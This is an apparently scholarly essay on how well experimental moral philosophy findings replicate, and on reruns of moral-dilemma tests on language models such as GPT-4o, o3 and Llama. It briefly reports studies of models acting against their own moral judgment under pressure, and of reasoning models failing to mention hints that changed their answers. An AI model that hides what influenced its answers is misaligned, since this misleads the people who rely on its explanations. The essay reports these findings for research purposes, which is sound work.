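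Researchers can separate the effect of a model's reasoning content from the effect of its length, which is hard to do with a person told to pause. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used scenarios in which models under pressure act against their own moral judgment. For OLMo-3, an open model, thinking about what was at stake lowered the probability of acting against its judgment by 7.7 percentage points more than an equally long task with no moral content did. Naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect of reasoning. So the content of the reasoning mattered, although OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the limit. The experiment tested whether a model's actions matched its judgments, so the same reasoning might not reduce order or framing effects on the judgments themselves.

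Text that looks like careful reflection is also weak evidence of better judgment. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from thinking models on general benchmarks, compared with 3% to 15% from other models. Yet the two kinds of model were about equally good at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models usually failed to mention the hints that had changed their answers. Similarly, Horvath notes that people can't easily detect the influence of order by introspection. So even when a philosopher sincerely reports having ignored the wording, or a model writes that it did, researchers still need to test the verdict under the other wording.

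## Which experimental philosophy findings replicated

Researchers often compare AI models' moral judgments with results from human experiments. They might test whether a model also judges Switch more harshly after Push, or treats "you" differently from a stranger. Many of the human experiments were small, and a small experiment can easily seem to show an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers can check whether an effect is real by replicating the experiment, which means running it again on new people.

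### Forty studies, run again

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported on replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, but only 36% of the replications did. Some critics expected experimental philosophy to do even worse because they saw it as psychology done by amateurs.

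*Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) reports how often the field's findings replicated in the X-Phi Replicability Project. The project drew on a list of 242 papers published between 2003 and 2015. For each year, the researchers selected the most cited paper and two others at random (one other for 2003). They added substitutes for a few studies that needed hard-to-recruit participants, such as Cantonese speakers. Twenty teams in eight countries completed 40 replications. For each original effect, the team chose a sample large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. The median sample was 85 people in the original studies and 183 in the replications.

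The teams considered 31 of the 40 replications (77.5%) successful. Of the 37 studies that had originally reported an effect, 29 (78.4%) again gave a significant result in the same direction. The strictest criterion required the new result to be compatible, allowing for sampling error, with an effect as large as the original. Of the 34 studies with usable figures, 24 (70.6%) met it. Effects also shrank less than in psychology. The average significant effect, measured as a correlation (*r*), fell from 0.39 to 0.34, while the psychology average had fallen from 0.40 to 0.20.

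That comparison makes experimental philosophy look slightly better than it should. Cova and colleagues told their teams to repeat the first experiment in each paper unless they had a good reason not to, while the psychology project repeated the last. Philosophers often put their most striking result first. Also, only eight of the 40 studies came from moral psychology, and most of the rest dealt with matters such as free will, knowledge and intentional action. The studies that replicated included Knobe's, which used a story about a chairman and the environment that Almeida and colleagues later gave to language models.

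### Changing the story or changing how people meet it

To explain the high success rate, Cova and colleagues sorted the studies by what the experimenters had varied. Content-based studies change what the vignette says, such as whether the chairman's programme harms or helps the environment. Context-based studies keep the content and change how or when people encounter it. Demographic studies compare different kinds of people. They then sorted 99 of the psychology studies the same way.

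| Type of effect | X-phi studies | Replicated | Average *r*, original | Average *r*, replication | Replicated in psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 31 | 90.3% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 64.5% |
| Context-based | 4 | 25.0% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 20.5% |
| Demographic | 4 | 25.0% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 31.3% |

The remaining x-phi study counted phrases on the internet and had no participants.

One of the four context-based studies (25%) replicated, and that study, by Hugh McCann (2005), had originally reported no effect. The three studies that had reported a context-based effect all failed to replicate.

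In one of the three, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2008) had people judge dilemmas while searching a stream of digits. The extra task slowed verdicts in favour of sacrificing someone but not verdicts against it. The replication departed from the original procedure, so its failure is weaker evidence than the other two failures. But Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled the published experiments on this and similar manipulations and found no statistically significant average effect on verdicts.

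Another study that failed to replicate, by Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene (2012), had reported that people accept more sacrifices after solving puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The puzzles were meant to make people more reflective, so the failed replication is further reason to doubt that briefly prompting people to reflect changes their moral judgments.

The third was the actor-observer study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz (2008). Fewer undergraduates in it said that "you" may throw the switch than said a stranger may, and Tobia and colleagues compared these figures with philosophers' answers. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed attempt by Cova's project. Wiegmann and Horvath found no significant effect either, and on Daily Nous they conclude that the bias is "probably a non-effect" in both philosophers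 and laypeople. Their result also casts doubt on the reversed pattern that Tobia and colleagues found in their small samples of philosophers.

Three failures are weak evidence about context-based effects in general. Even if 63% of such effects could be replicated, three randomly chosen ones would all fail about one time in twenty. The psychology figures are stronger evidence, since they include 44 context-based studies, but few of those are likely to resemble a test of moral consistency. The boundaries between categories are also unclear, since Cova and colleagues moved a study by Shaun Nichols from the demographic group to the content-based one after readers commented on an earlier draft.

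### What a failed replication can hide

Two of the project's co-authors, Edouard Machery and Jonathan Phillips, argued about the breakdown in the comments under Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*. Machery objected that the demographic effects were smaller and so harder to detect. Phillips answered that one of the replications, with 422 people, had a better than 80% chance of detecting even a small effect. Machery then noticed that Phillips had entered the total number of people where the software required the number in each group, and that the true chance was close to 50%.

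Replications of context-based effects can also miss a real effect that is smaller than the published one. A study needs about 260 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22. If the true correlation is half that size, the same study has only about a 44% chance of detecting it. True effects are often smaller than published ones because journals are more likely to publish significant results, and small studies produce such results mainly when chance exaggerates the effect.

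Low power can't fully explain the context-based failures, though. Small replications often miss significance even when the effects are real, but their average effect should still be clearly above zero. The four context-based replications averaged 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07 for samples of the project's typical size, so a true average near the original 0.22 is very unlikely.

A badly worded question can also make a replication fail. In 2004, Machery and his colleagues found that people from different cultures disagree about whom a character called John is referring to when he uses the name "Gödel" but has a false belief about what Gödel did. Cova and colleagues could not replicate this, although other groups had. Justin Sytsma pointed out on Daily Nous that the original question is ambiguous, because it can be answered from John's point of view or the narrator's. The successful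 replications he discussed had used a clearer version. Anyone who gives a published vignette to a model word for word should therefore check whether later researchers had to correct its wording.

### An effect that shrank from 41 points to about 10

Even an effect that replicates can be much less important than it first seemed. Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked participants whether people can be morally responsible in a universe where everything that happens is fully caused by what happened before. In that universe, 23% said a man who cheated on his taxes was fully responsible, while 64% said the same of a man who committed rape. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotion leads people to hold someone responsible even when doing so contradicts their own theory of responsibility.

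Feltz and Florian Cova later pooled several unpublished replications. The effect was statistically significant, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 17% in the original experiment, assuming two groups of equal size. If answers were split roughly as in the original, 1% (a correlation of 0.1) corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points, compared with the original 41.

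Cova and colleagues use this case to show why counting significant results isn't enough. By that criterion the effect replicated. But a gap of 41 points changes what most people say, and a gap of 10 points usually doesn't, so the smaller effect gives much less support to the theory that emotion drives these judgments. Knobe agreed that the later estimate was in tension with the original conclusions. (The two crimes also differ in seriousness, so even a large gap would not have isolated emotion.)

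### Disgust that has nothing to do with the case

Other experiments tried to change participants' feelings without changing the story. In 2008 Simone Schnall and her colleagues reported that people made harsher moral judgments when they sat at a filthy desk or smelled a fart spray, though in some of the experiments this was true only of people who were unusually attentive to their own bodies. Psychologists call such disgust incidental because its source is unrelated to the case.

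In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies of incidental disgust. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.11). When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect vanished (*d* = −0.01).

A direct replication reached much the same conclusion. Kendall Eskine and colleagues had given 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those given the bitter drink judged wrongdoing more severely. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues combined 11 replications with a total of 1,137 people and found no reliable effect. Such a finding can arise because the original sample was small. With 19 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups reaches significance only if *d* is at least 0.66. A study of that size can therefore report either a large effect or none, and large effects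 are more likely to be published.

### Trolley cases, order and wording

The difference between Switch and Push has replicated far better. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries. Overall, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Push, and Switch was more acceptable than Push in every country. This is a content-based effect, since the two stories describe different acts. It is a good test of whether a model's verdicts resemble people's, but not of whether the model's verdicts are consistent.

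Order effects on trolley cases have also replicated fairly well. Several research groups have found that people judge Switch more harshly after Push, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman replicated this in 2015 with more than 1,400 participants. Matthew Liao and colleagues reported a similar effect on a third case, in which the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. People were less willing to permit diverting the trolley after reading Push than after reading Switch.

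Some other order effects have replicated less reliably than those for trolley verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that order affected which principles philosophers endorsed did not replicate in 2015. A well-known example outside ethics is the Truetemp case, in which a man's brain has been altered so that his beliefs about the temperature are always correct, though he has no idea why. Stacey Swain and colleagues reported in 2008 that whether people say he *knows* the temperature depends on which case they read first. Three later experiments did not consistently reproduce the predicted order effects.

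Gain-loss framing is among the best supported of these effects. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the first Many Labs project, describes tests of 13 psychological effects in 36 samples. The disease case replicated with an effect of about *d* = 0.6, roughly half the original size. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pools experiments that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 when different people read the two versions, and 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The effect therefore appears to be real, but the published studies probably overestimate its size.

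### Why priming failed when framing held

Disgust experiments belong to a wider family of studies on priming, in which something unrelated to the question is supposed to influence the answer. Knobe recalls the idea that holding a hot coffee or seeing a picture of dollar bills could change how people think. He notes that many researchers once treated priming and framing as evidence for the same picture, in which almost anything can push a judgment around. (Priming is real in simpler tasks. As a reader reminded him, seeing one word can make a related word easier to detect.)

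The first Many Labs project tested both framing and priming effects. Gain-loss framing replicated, but neither of the two priming effects did. The original priming studies had reported that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative and that seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system. The researchers combined all 13 studies into a single short session, so differences between laboratories or participants are unlikely to explain why framing replicated and priming did not.

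A more plausible explanation is that people have to use the wording of a question to answer it. Someone choosing between programmes in the disease case must think about either the people saved or the people who die, and each description suggests a reason for a different choice. A dirty desk suggests no reason to condemn anyone, so it could only affect judgments indirectly, and people can easily ignore it. Cova and colleagues similarly argue that context-based effects often depend on people not noticing the manipulation, whereas people can partly observe content-based effects in themselves. They add that philosophers have predicted some content-based effects without running an experiment. Knobe himself thinks framing reveals stable intuitions that conflict.

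If this explanation is right, the distinction between content and context is only a rough guide to what will replicate. Gain-loss framing and case order are both context-based by Cova and colleagues' definition, since the facts stay the same, but both have replicated better than the four studies in their sample would suggest. The actor-observer effect shows that changing a question's wording isn't enough to reliably change the answers. Switching between "you" and "John" changes the question, but apparently gives most people no reason to answer differently.

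### Checking the human effect before comparing a model

Most consistency tests of models change the context by reversing the options, rewording the question, putting another case first or moving the instructions. The 90% replication rate for content-based studies is therefore weak evidence about whether the human effects behind these tests are reliable, and each effect needs to be checked separately.

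Suppose a model is 25 percentage points less likely to approve of throwing the switch when the prompt says "you" instead of "John". A researcher relying on the 2008 study would conclude that the model shares a human bias. Given the failed replication and Wiegmann and Horvath's result, the model is more likely to have a bias that people lack. The researcher would also wrongly credit a model whose verdict stayed the same with avoiding a human error.

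An effect that failed to replicate in people may still appear in language models. A person can ignore a filthy desk while reading a vignette, but a model computes its answer from the whole prompt, including any unrelated passage about a filthy desk. Researchers have to test the model itself to learn whether such passages affect its verdicts.

Claims that a model amplifies a human effect also require a reliable estimate of the effect's size. In the original disease experiment, the two wordings produced a gap of 50 percentage points. Among the non-philosopher academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the gap was 40 points. The Many Labs figure of 0.6 corresponds to roughly 27 points if answers are split about evenly overall. GPT-4o's gap of 41 points in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment is smaller than the gap in the original experiment, about the same as the academics' gap, and about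 one and a half times the Many Labs estimate. Cheung and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by giving their dilemmas to new samples of people as well as to the models, so they didn't have to compare the models with people from an older study that used different materials.

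## Moral findings about models that did not hold up

Researchers can rerun an experiment on a language model without recruiting anyone, just by sending the prompts again. They have done this with two published findings about models' moral verdicts. Both times, much of the original pattern reappeared, but most of the conclusions drawn from it did not hold up.

### Whether reasoning makes a model utilitarian

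*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) tested whether a model that reasons before answering gives more utilitarian verdicts. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, which in both Switch and Push means saving the five. The idea came from Joshua Greene's research, which links utilitarian judgments in people to unemotional deliberation.

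They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a few months later, and sent each prompt 1,000 times. The Switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die. The Push prompt had the same form.

| Reply | GPT-4o, Switch | o1-mini, Switch | GPT-4o, Push | o1-mini, Push |
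|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues saw clear evidence of a shift in ethical stance, which they called a "utilitarian turn". They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to check whether the answers were consistent.

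Johannes Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* reran the experiment in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so Himmelreich used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On the original Switch prompt, GPT-4o answered "yes" 30.3% of the time, o3 87.2% and o3-mini 100%, so the gap reappeared. But GPT-4o-mini, without reasoning, answered "yes" 99.2% of the time.

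GPT-4o-mini is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its "yes" on Switch is little evidence of its stance. When the question was whether *not* to pull the lever, so that "yes" meant leaving it alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" in 91 of 100 runs, while o3-mini switched to "no" every time. GPT-4o-mini doesn't always say "yes", though, since it rejected the push in 92% of runs.

The stronger evidence comes from rewording the prompt. Himmelreich ran all the versions on the same day. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

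| Case and model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Push, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

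On Switch, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears in the last two columns. In the first column, 21% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals and another 48% discussed the dilemma or asked for details without answering, so 69% took no side. GPT-4o's low share of "yes" answers therefore came mostly from these replies, not from replies that opposed pulling the lever.

Himmelreich attributes the missing answers to the phrase "Should I?", which may trigger a safety response because it is a request for advice. The results fit that explanation poorly, because the version that describes the case also includes "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered "yes" to it every time. Some of its evasive replies to the original prompt included a question about which scenario the user meant, so the missing description probably contributed to the problem. As printed in the supplement,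 the described and "permissible" versions also leave out the request for the number of deaths, so they differ from the original in more than the intended change.

Another version in the supplement complicates the conclusion that all four models share a utilitarian default. When the prompt asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o never refused, but it answered "no" 59% of the time and "yes" 38%, so removing the refusals was not enough to produce a utilitarian answer. Perhaps "you" made the question about what an AI should do.

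The finding about Push partly held up. GPT-4o never endorsed the push under any of the four wordings, while both reasoning models sometimes did. o3-mini endorsed it in most runs when the prompt described the case. On the original prompt, however, both answered "no" more often than "yes", whereas o1-mini had answered "yes" more often. Nobody can now check whether o1-mini was unusual or something else had changed.

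### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent, but asking whether an act is permissible differs from asking whether you should do it. An act is permissible if doing it would not be wrong, whereas saying that you should do it recommends it. Many people think that turning the trolley is allowed but not required, so a judge can consistently call an act permissible and decline to recommend it. For Push, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 92% of the time when the question used "permissible" and 7% when it used "should". That could be a coherent position, although its answers on Switch are a reason not to assume so.

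The reverse pattern is harder to defend, because an act that you should do must at least be permissible. Yet o3 answered that the user should push the man in 43% of runs when the prompt described the case, and that pushing him is permissible in only 9% of runs when the prompt only named it. The description, rather than the change of question, may explain the difference. To test this, a researcher would need to also ask whether the push is permissible in the described case, which none of Himmelreich's four Push prompts did.

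GPT-4o went from 14% to 100% on Switch with "Should I?" in both prompts, so that result doesn't depend on treating the two questions as equivalent. But a researcher who had tested only the "permissible" wording could not have known whether the model had changed its verdict or answered a different question.

### How to count a refusal

GPT-4o often began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich, following the original study, counted such replies as unclear answers. A stricter rule that counts them as refusals raises the refusal rate on the 1,000 runs of the Switch prompt from 13.7% to 43.6%, without changing any "yes" or "no" answers.

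Leaving out refusals can change a conclusion much more. Pfeffer and colleagues reported every category in a table but also drew a graph without the refusals, in which o1-mini's "yes" rate on Push is 60% instead of 40%. Leaving them out of Himmelreich's rerun would raise o3-mini's rate from 3.4% to about 30%, but that figure would be based on only 115 of the 1,000 replies.

Some researchers instead repeat the question when a model refuses to answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) describes making up to ten attempts per scenario to get a valid answer. If the attempts are independent, this gives almost the same share of each answer as discarding the refusals, but the final dataset looks complete, so readers can't see how often the model refused.

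A more cautious method is to calculate bounds. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original prompt in 14% of the runs and took no side in 69%. The true share of "yes" answers is therefore 14% if every missing answer would have been "no", and 83% if every one would have been "yes". This range is so wide that the prompt provides almost no information about GPT-4o's stance on Switch.

### The same model nine days later

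GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original prompt was 30.3% on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, even though the prompt, the settings and the dated model version were the same. The second figure comes from only 100 runs, but chance would very rarely produce such a large drop. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the runs. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but the data can't confirm this.

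Most of the change was a rise in the share of GPT-4o's replies that took no side, from 49% to 69%. Of the replies that took a side, 57% were "yes" in the original study, 59% on 5 March and 45% on 14 March. The last figure is based on 31 replies and is compatible with no change. So the drift may have increased refusals while leaving the model's leaning on Switch roughly unchanged.

Huang found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026, although Anthropic's documentation describes the model behind that name as fixed. With reasoning off, one measure of the influence of printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, but the bias towards "no" stayed at −0.273, so a researcher who tracked only that bias would have seen no change. The −0.176 estimate is imprecise because it comes from 11 groups of questions. In the same period, the model began to refuse the two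 dilemmas about a vet.

Models' answers to non-moral questions also drift. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports large changes in GPT models' answers to identical prediction tasks over 18 months. When a developer replaces a model, earlier results may be weak evidence about the new version. *From Prompts to Constructs* therefore treats evidence of reliability as valid only until the next release.

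### Which lives a model would spare

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave scenarios of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B. Each scenario offered a choice between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the groups of potential victims differed in features such as number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. Takemoto then estimated how much each feature raised the probability of being spared. GPT-4 was given 10,000 scenarios because of cost, and each of the other models was given 50,000.

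Takemoto concluded that most of the models, like people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The models' preferences also seemed more uncompromising than people's, and the models differed in some details. Llama 2, for example, appeared to favour people of high social status and, slightly, men. The analysis excluded replies that chose neither case, which made up about 20% of Llama 2's replies. It also omitted a larger version of Llama 2 because that model almost never chose a case.

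Oh and Demberg repeated the procedure with Llama 2 7B and got virtually identical results. But with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. That was suspicious, because a model that always chooses "(B)" should show no preferences if the researcher has counterbalanced the cases.

The program that generated the scenarios had not done so. In about 75% of the scenarios that compared group sizes, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group. Choosing Case 1 also usually spared the old, the fit, men and people of high status. The effect on the results is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which Case 1 spares the larger group, and let *q* be the probability that a model chooses Case 1 whatever the scenario. The rate at which the model spares the larger group, minus the rate at which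 it spares the smaller one, is then

(2*s* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

With *s* at 0.75, a model that always chooses Case 1 seems to favour larger groups by 50 percentage points, and one that always chooses Case 2 seems to favour smaller groups by the same amount. With *s* at 0.5, the difference is zero for any *q*.

The imbalance explains the results with "(A)" and "(B)" better than it explains the original ones. When Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid replies. A bias of that size, if it was the same in every scenario, would create a false preference of only 3 points.

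### What survived the retest

Next, Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and tested more models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed several preferences, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, showed almost no preferences, and one of them chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios.

Oh and Demberg then presented the scenarios to four open models in 16 formats, varying details such as the labels, the order of the cases and the punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the scenarios. This is a strict test, because a model with an independent 85% chance of repeating its original answer in each of the other 15 formats would pass it for only 9% of scenarios. Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6 but didn't measure how often answers changed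 when the same prompt was repeated, so some of the changes may be due to random sampling.

The results for separate features are more informative. For each feature, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios that differed in that feature alone. They compared three answers, one to the original prompt and one to an altered prompt with each of two sets of labels, and counted a flip whenever the three were not all the same. Random answers would produce a flip 75% of the time.

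| What differs between the groups | Average flip rate, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Sex | 70% |

The preferences for humans and for larger groups therefore held up fairly well in this model. Mistral 7B also flipped least on these two features, at 36% and 30%, but the two smaller Llama models flipped often on every feature. The results no longer supported claims about finer preferences, such as a leaning towards the less fit. Oh and Demberg did not run the 16 formats on GPT-4 and did not retest PaLM 2 at all, so they showed that the original method was unreliable but did not establish what those two models prefer.

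Oh and Demberg go further and conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas. In a control test, the models had to choose between killing people and sparing them, and Llama 3.1 70B was right about 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. Since it could clearly follow the instructions, they blame its instability on the dilemmas. But a model with no preference between a man and a woman still has to pick one, and small changes in format can then decide the answer. Many people would want a self-driving car to have no such preference. A flip rate near chance when the choice is between a man and a woman is evidence against Takemoto's finding of a preference, but not by itself a moral failure.

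Takemoto (2026) has since extended the method to 75 model configurations in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, and found that larger models' preferences are closer to people's, with the distance shrinking by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. The paper refers readers to the 2024 paper for its prompts, scenario generation and coding of replies. If the scenarios are still unbalanced, a weaker bias toward a particular label in larger models could explain part of the trend, because it would bring their measured preferences closer to people's even if their moral leanings were the same as smaller models'.

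### Why these failures differ from the human ones

Small samples and publication bias probably explain why many studies of people failed to replicate, including the bitter-drink study. The two studies of models had enough data. Pfeffer and colleagues collected 1,000 replies per condition, and the difference they found on Switch was far too large to be due to chance.

Exact repetition would therefore have exposed neither of these failures, although it exposed many in research on people. Llama 2 reproduced its earlier preferences almost perfectly because the repetition used the same unbalanced scenarios. The weak point was the inference from the numbers to a moral stance, which researchers could test only by changing the prompt. Single prompts can also mislead in research on people, as the ambiguous "Gödel" question did, but trivial rewording rarely moves people's answers from 14% to 100%.

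A company can alter a model's behaviour overnight without renaming it, or withdraw the model altogether. This problem has no close counterpart in studies of people, whose opinions shift over years. Flexible analysis is common in studies of both people and models, but may be worse with models. Because a new run costs so little, a researcher can try many prompts and several rules for handling refusals, then report the combination with the most striking result.

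### What researchers should do and report

Testing several wordings is the most important precaution, and it takes few runs. Himmelreich needed only 100 per wording. The wordings should vary one factor at a time or cross the factors fully. For the trolley prompts, that would mean treating the description of the case, the choice between "should" and "permissible", and the request for the number of deaths as separate factors.

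Before testing a real model, researchers can run their analysis on a simulated judge that always picks the first option. If the judge appears to have moral preferences, the materials are unbalanced. On Takemoto's scenarios, this check would have shown a 50-point preference for larger groups.

Researchers should also preregister their work by publishing the prompts, the main comparison and the rules for coding replies before collecting the data. Huang came close to this by storing a fixed copy of the predictions for ten new dilemmas before analyzing the yes-no answers to them, though without an outside timestamp. Preregistration protects less against selection with models than with people, because a researcher can privately try a hundred prompts and then register the one that worked. Listing every prompt tried, including those from pilot runs, would help readers judge how much selection took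 place.

Researchers should save the raw text, date, settings and exact model version for every reply. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration that served the request. Himmelreich did not record it and so could not check whether it had changed between the two dates. The way a prompt is sent can also change what the model receives. Huang found that Claude's command-line tool, by default, added a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering to each question. Sending requests directly through the developer's programming interface avoids this.

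Repeating part of the experiment on another date shows whether the system has drifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first measuring the noise floor with a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. If data collection takes several weeks, researchers should mix the wordings within each session so that a change in the system between sessions doesn't look like an effect of wording.

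Researchers should report the coding rule and a few borderline examples along with the rates of refusals and unclear answers for each wording. They should also report if a different rule or the bounds would reverse the conclusion. Including at least one model with downloadable weights lets other researchers rerun the test on it after the commercial models are withdrawn, as o1-mini has been.

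## What an inconsistency shows, and what consistency does not

Suppose a researcher has taken all these precautions and the model's verdict on Switch still depends on the wording. Philosophers debated what follows from such a result in people before anyone tested a language model this way, and much of what they said applies to both.

### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps, which amount to this:

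1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in some circumstances, and we ought to know it, we need independent support before relying on them there.
2. Where framing effects influence our moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence our moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances we need independent support before relying on our moral intuitions.

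Sinnott-Armstrong counts effects of order, as well as wording, as framing effects. Wording can't change whether an act is wrong, so someone who would condemn turning the trolley when the question mentions killing, but accept it when the question mentions saving, must be mistaken in one of those judgments. We can know this without knowing which judgment is right, which is useful in ethics because there is no agreed list of correct answers.

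The conclusion is only that we need some other reason to accept any particular intuition, not that the intuition is false. Likewise, a user who knows that a model's verdict depends on how she words the question would need some other reason to accept the verdict.

### Whether the effects are large enough

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is hasty, because an effect could exist and still rarely change a verdict. The relevant measure is the probability that someone would have given the opposite verdict under the other frame, which she estimates from the difference between groups.

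In one of her examples, from an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Of the people who first read a version in which Nick and Kathy are strangers, 88% judged the lie worse when the two are friends. Of those who read the friends version first, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she estimates a 22% chance that the order determined a person's answer and a 78% chance that it didn't.

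She repeated this calculation for the other studies she knew of that asked for a moral judgment and reported usable figures. Across 30 framing effects, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, and the figure was below 70% for only four effects. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief loses its justification if the chance of error is as high as 45%. She argues that, by that standard, typical framing effects are too small to show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable.

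Three of the four low figures come from the five-case trolley experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, which had only 25 people in each order. The fourth comes from undergraduates who judged either "you" or "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is irrelevant, but leaving out all four of her actor-observer figures raises the average only from 80% to 81%.

Later evidence suggests that she did not underestimate the average shift. McDonald and colleagues analyzed 146 experiments with 49,564 people. If answers are split about evenly, the average effect they found corresponds to a gap of roughly 22 percentage points, or about 10 after correcting for publication bias. But those experiments compared positive and negative descriptions, whereas most of hers varied the order.

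But a difference between groups shows only the net change. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the 80% is the largest share that could have been unaffected. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this is why between-subjects experiments can't measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four kinds of framing on people who saw both versions, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

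Counting individual changes creates the opposite problem, because some people change their verdicts even when the dilemma stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names changed. On Push, 10% moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, as did 16% and 20% on two other dilemmas, Shark and Gas. These figures give a human baseline for random change, though some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons in the meantime.

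People outside a laboratory may also encounter several frames at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and replies that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine.

Another objection is that framing affects how strongly people hold their moral verdicts. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy even if most verdicts stay the same. With a model, a change in strength can directly affect the answers users get. If rewording lowers the probability of "permissible" from 95% to 70%, the most common verdict stays the same, but the share of users who get a different one rises from 5% to 30%.

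Demaree-Cotton's method gives such different results for different tests of models that a single reliability figure for a model's moral judgment would hide the variation. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the gaps between gain and loss wording without information cards ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points, so the wording left at most 73% of choices unaffected in the most consistent model and 21% in the least consistent. This maximum was below 55% for four of the six models. Demaree-Cotton would exclude these figures because the questions asked for a choice rather than a moral judgment and the models answered without reasoning. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of everyday conflicts, trivial edits changed only 7.5% of verdicts.

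### Unstable verdicts or conflicting ones

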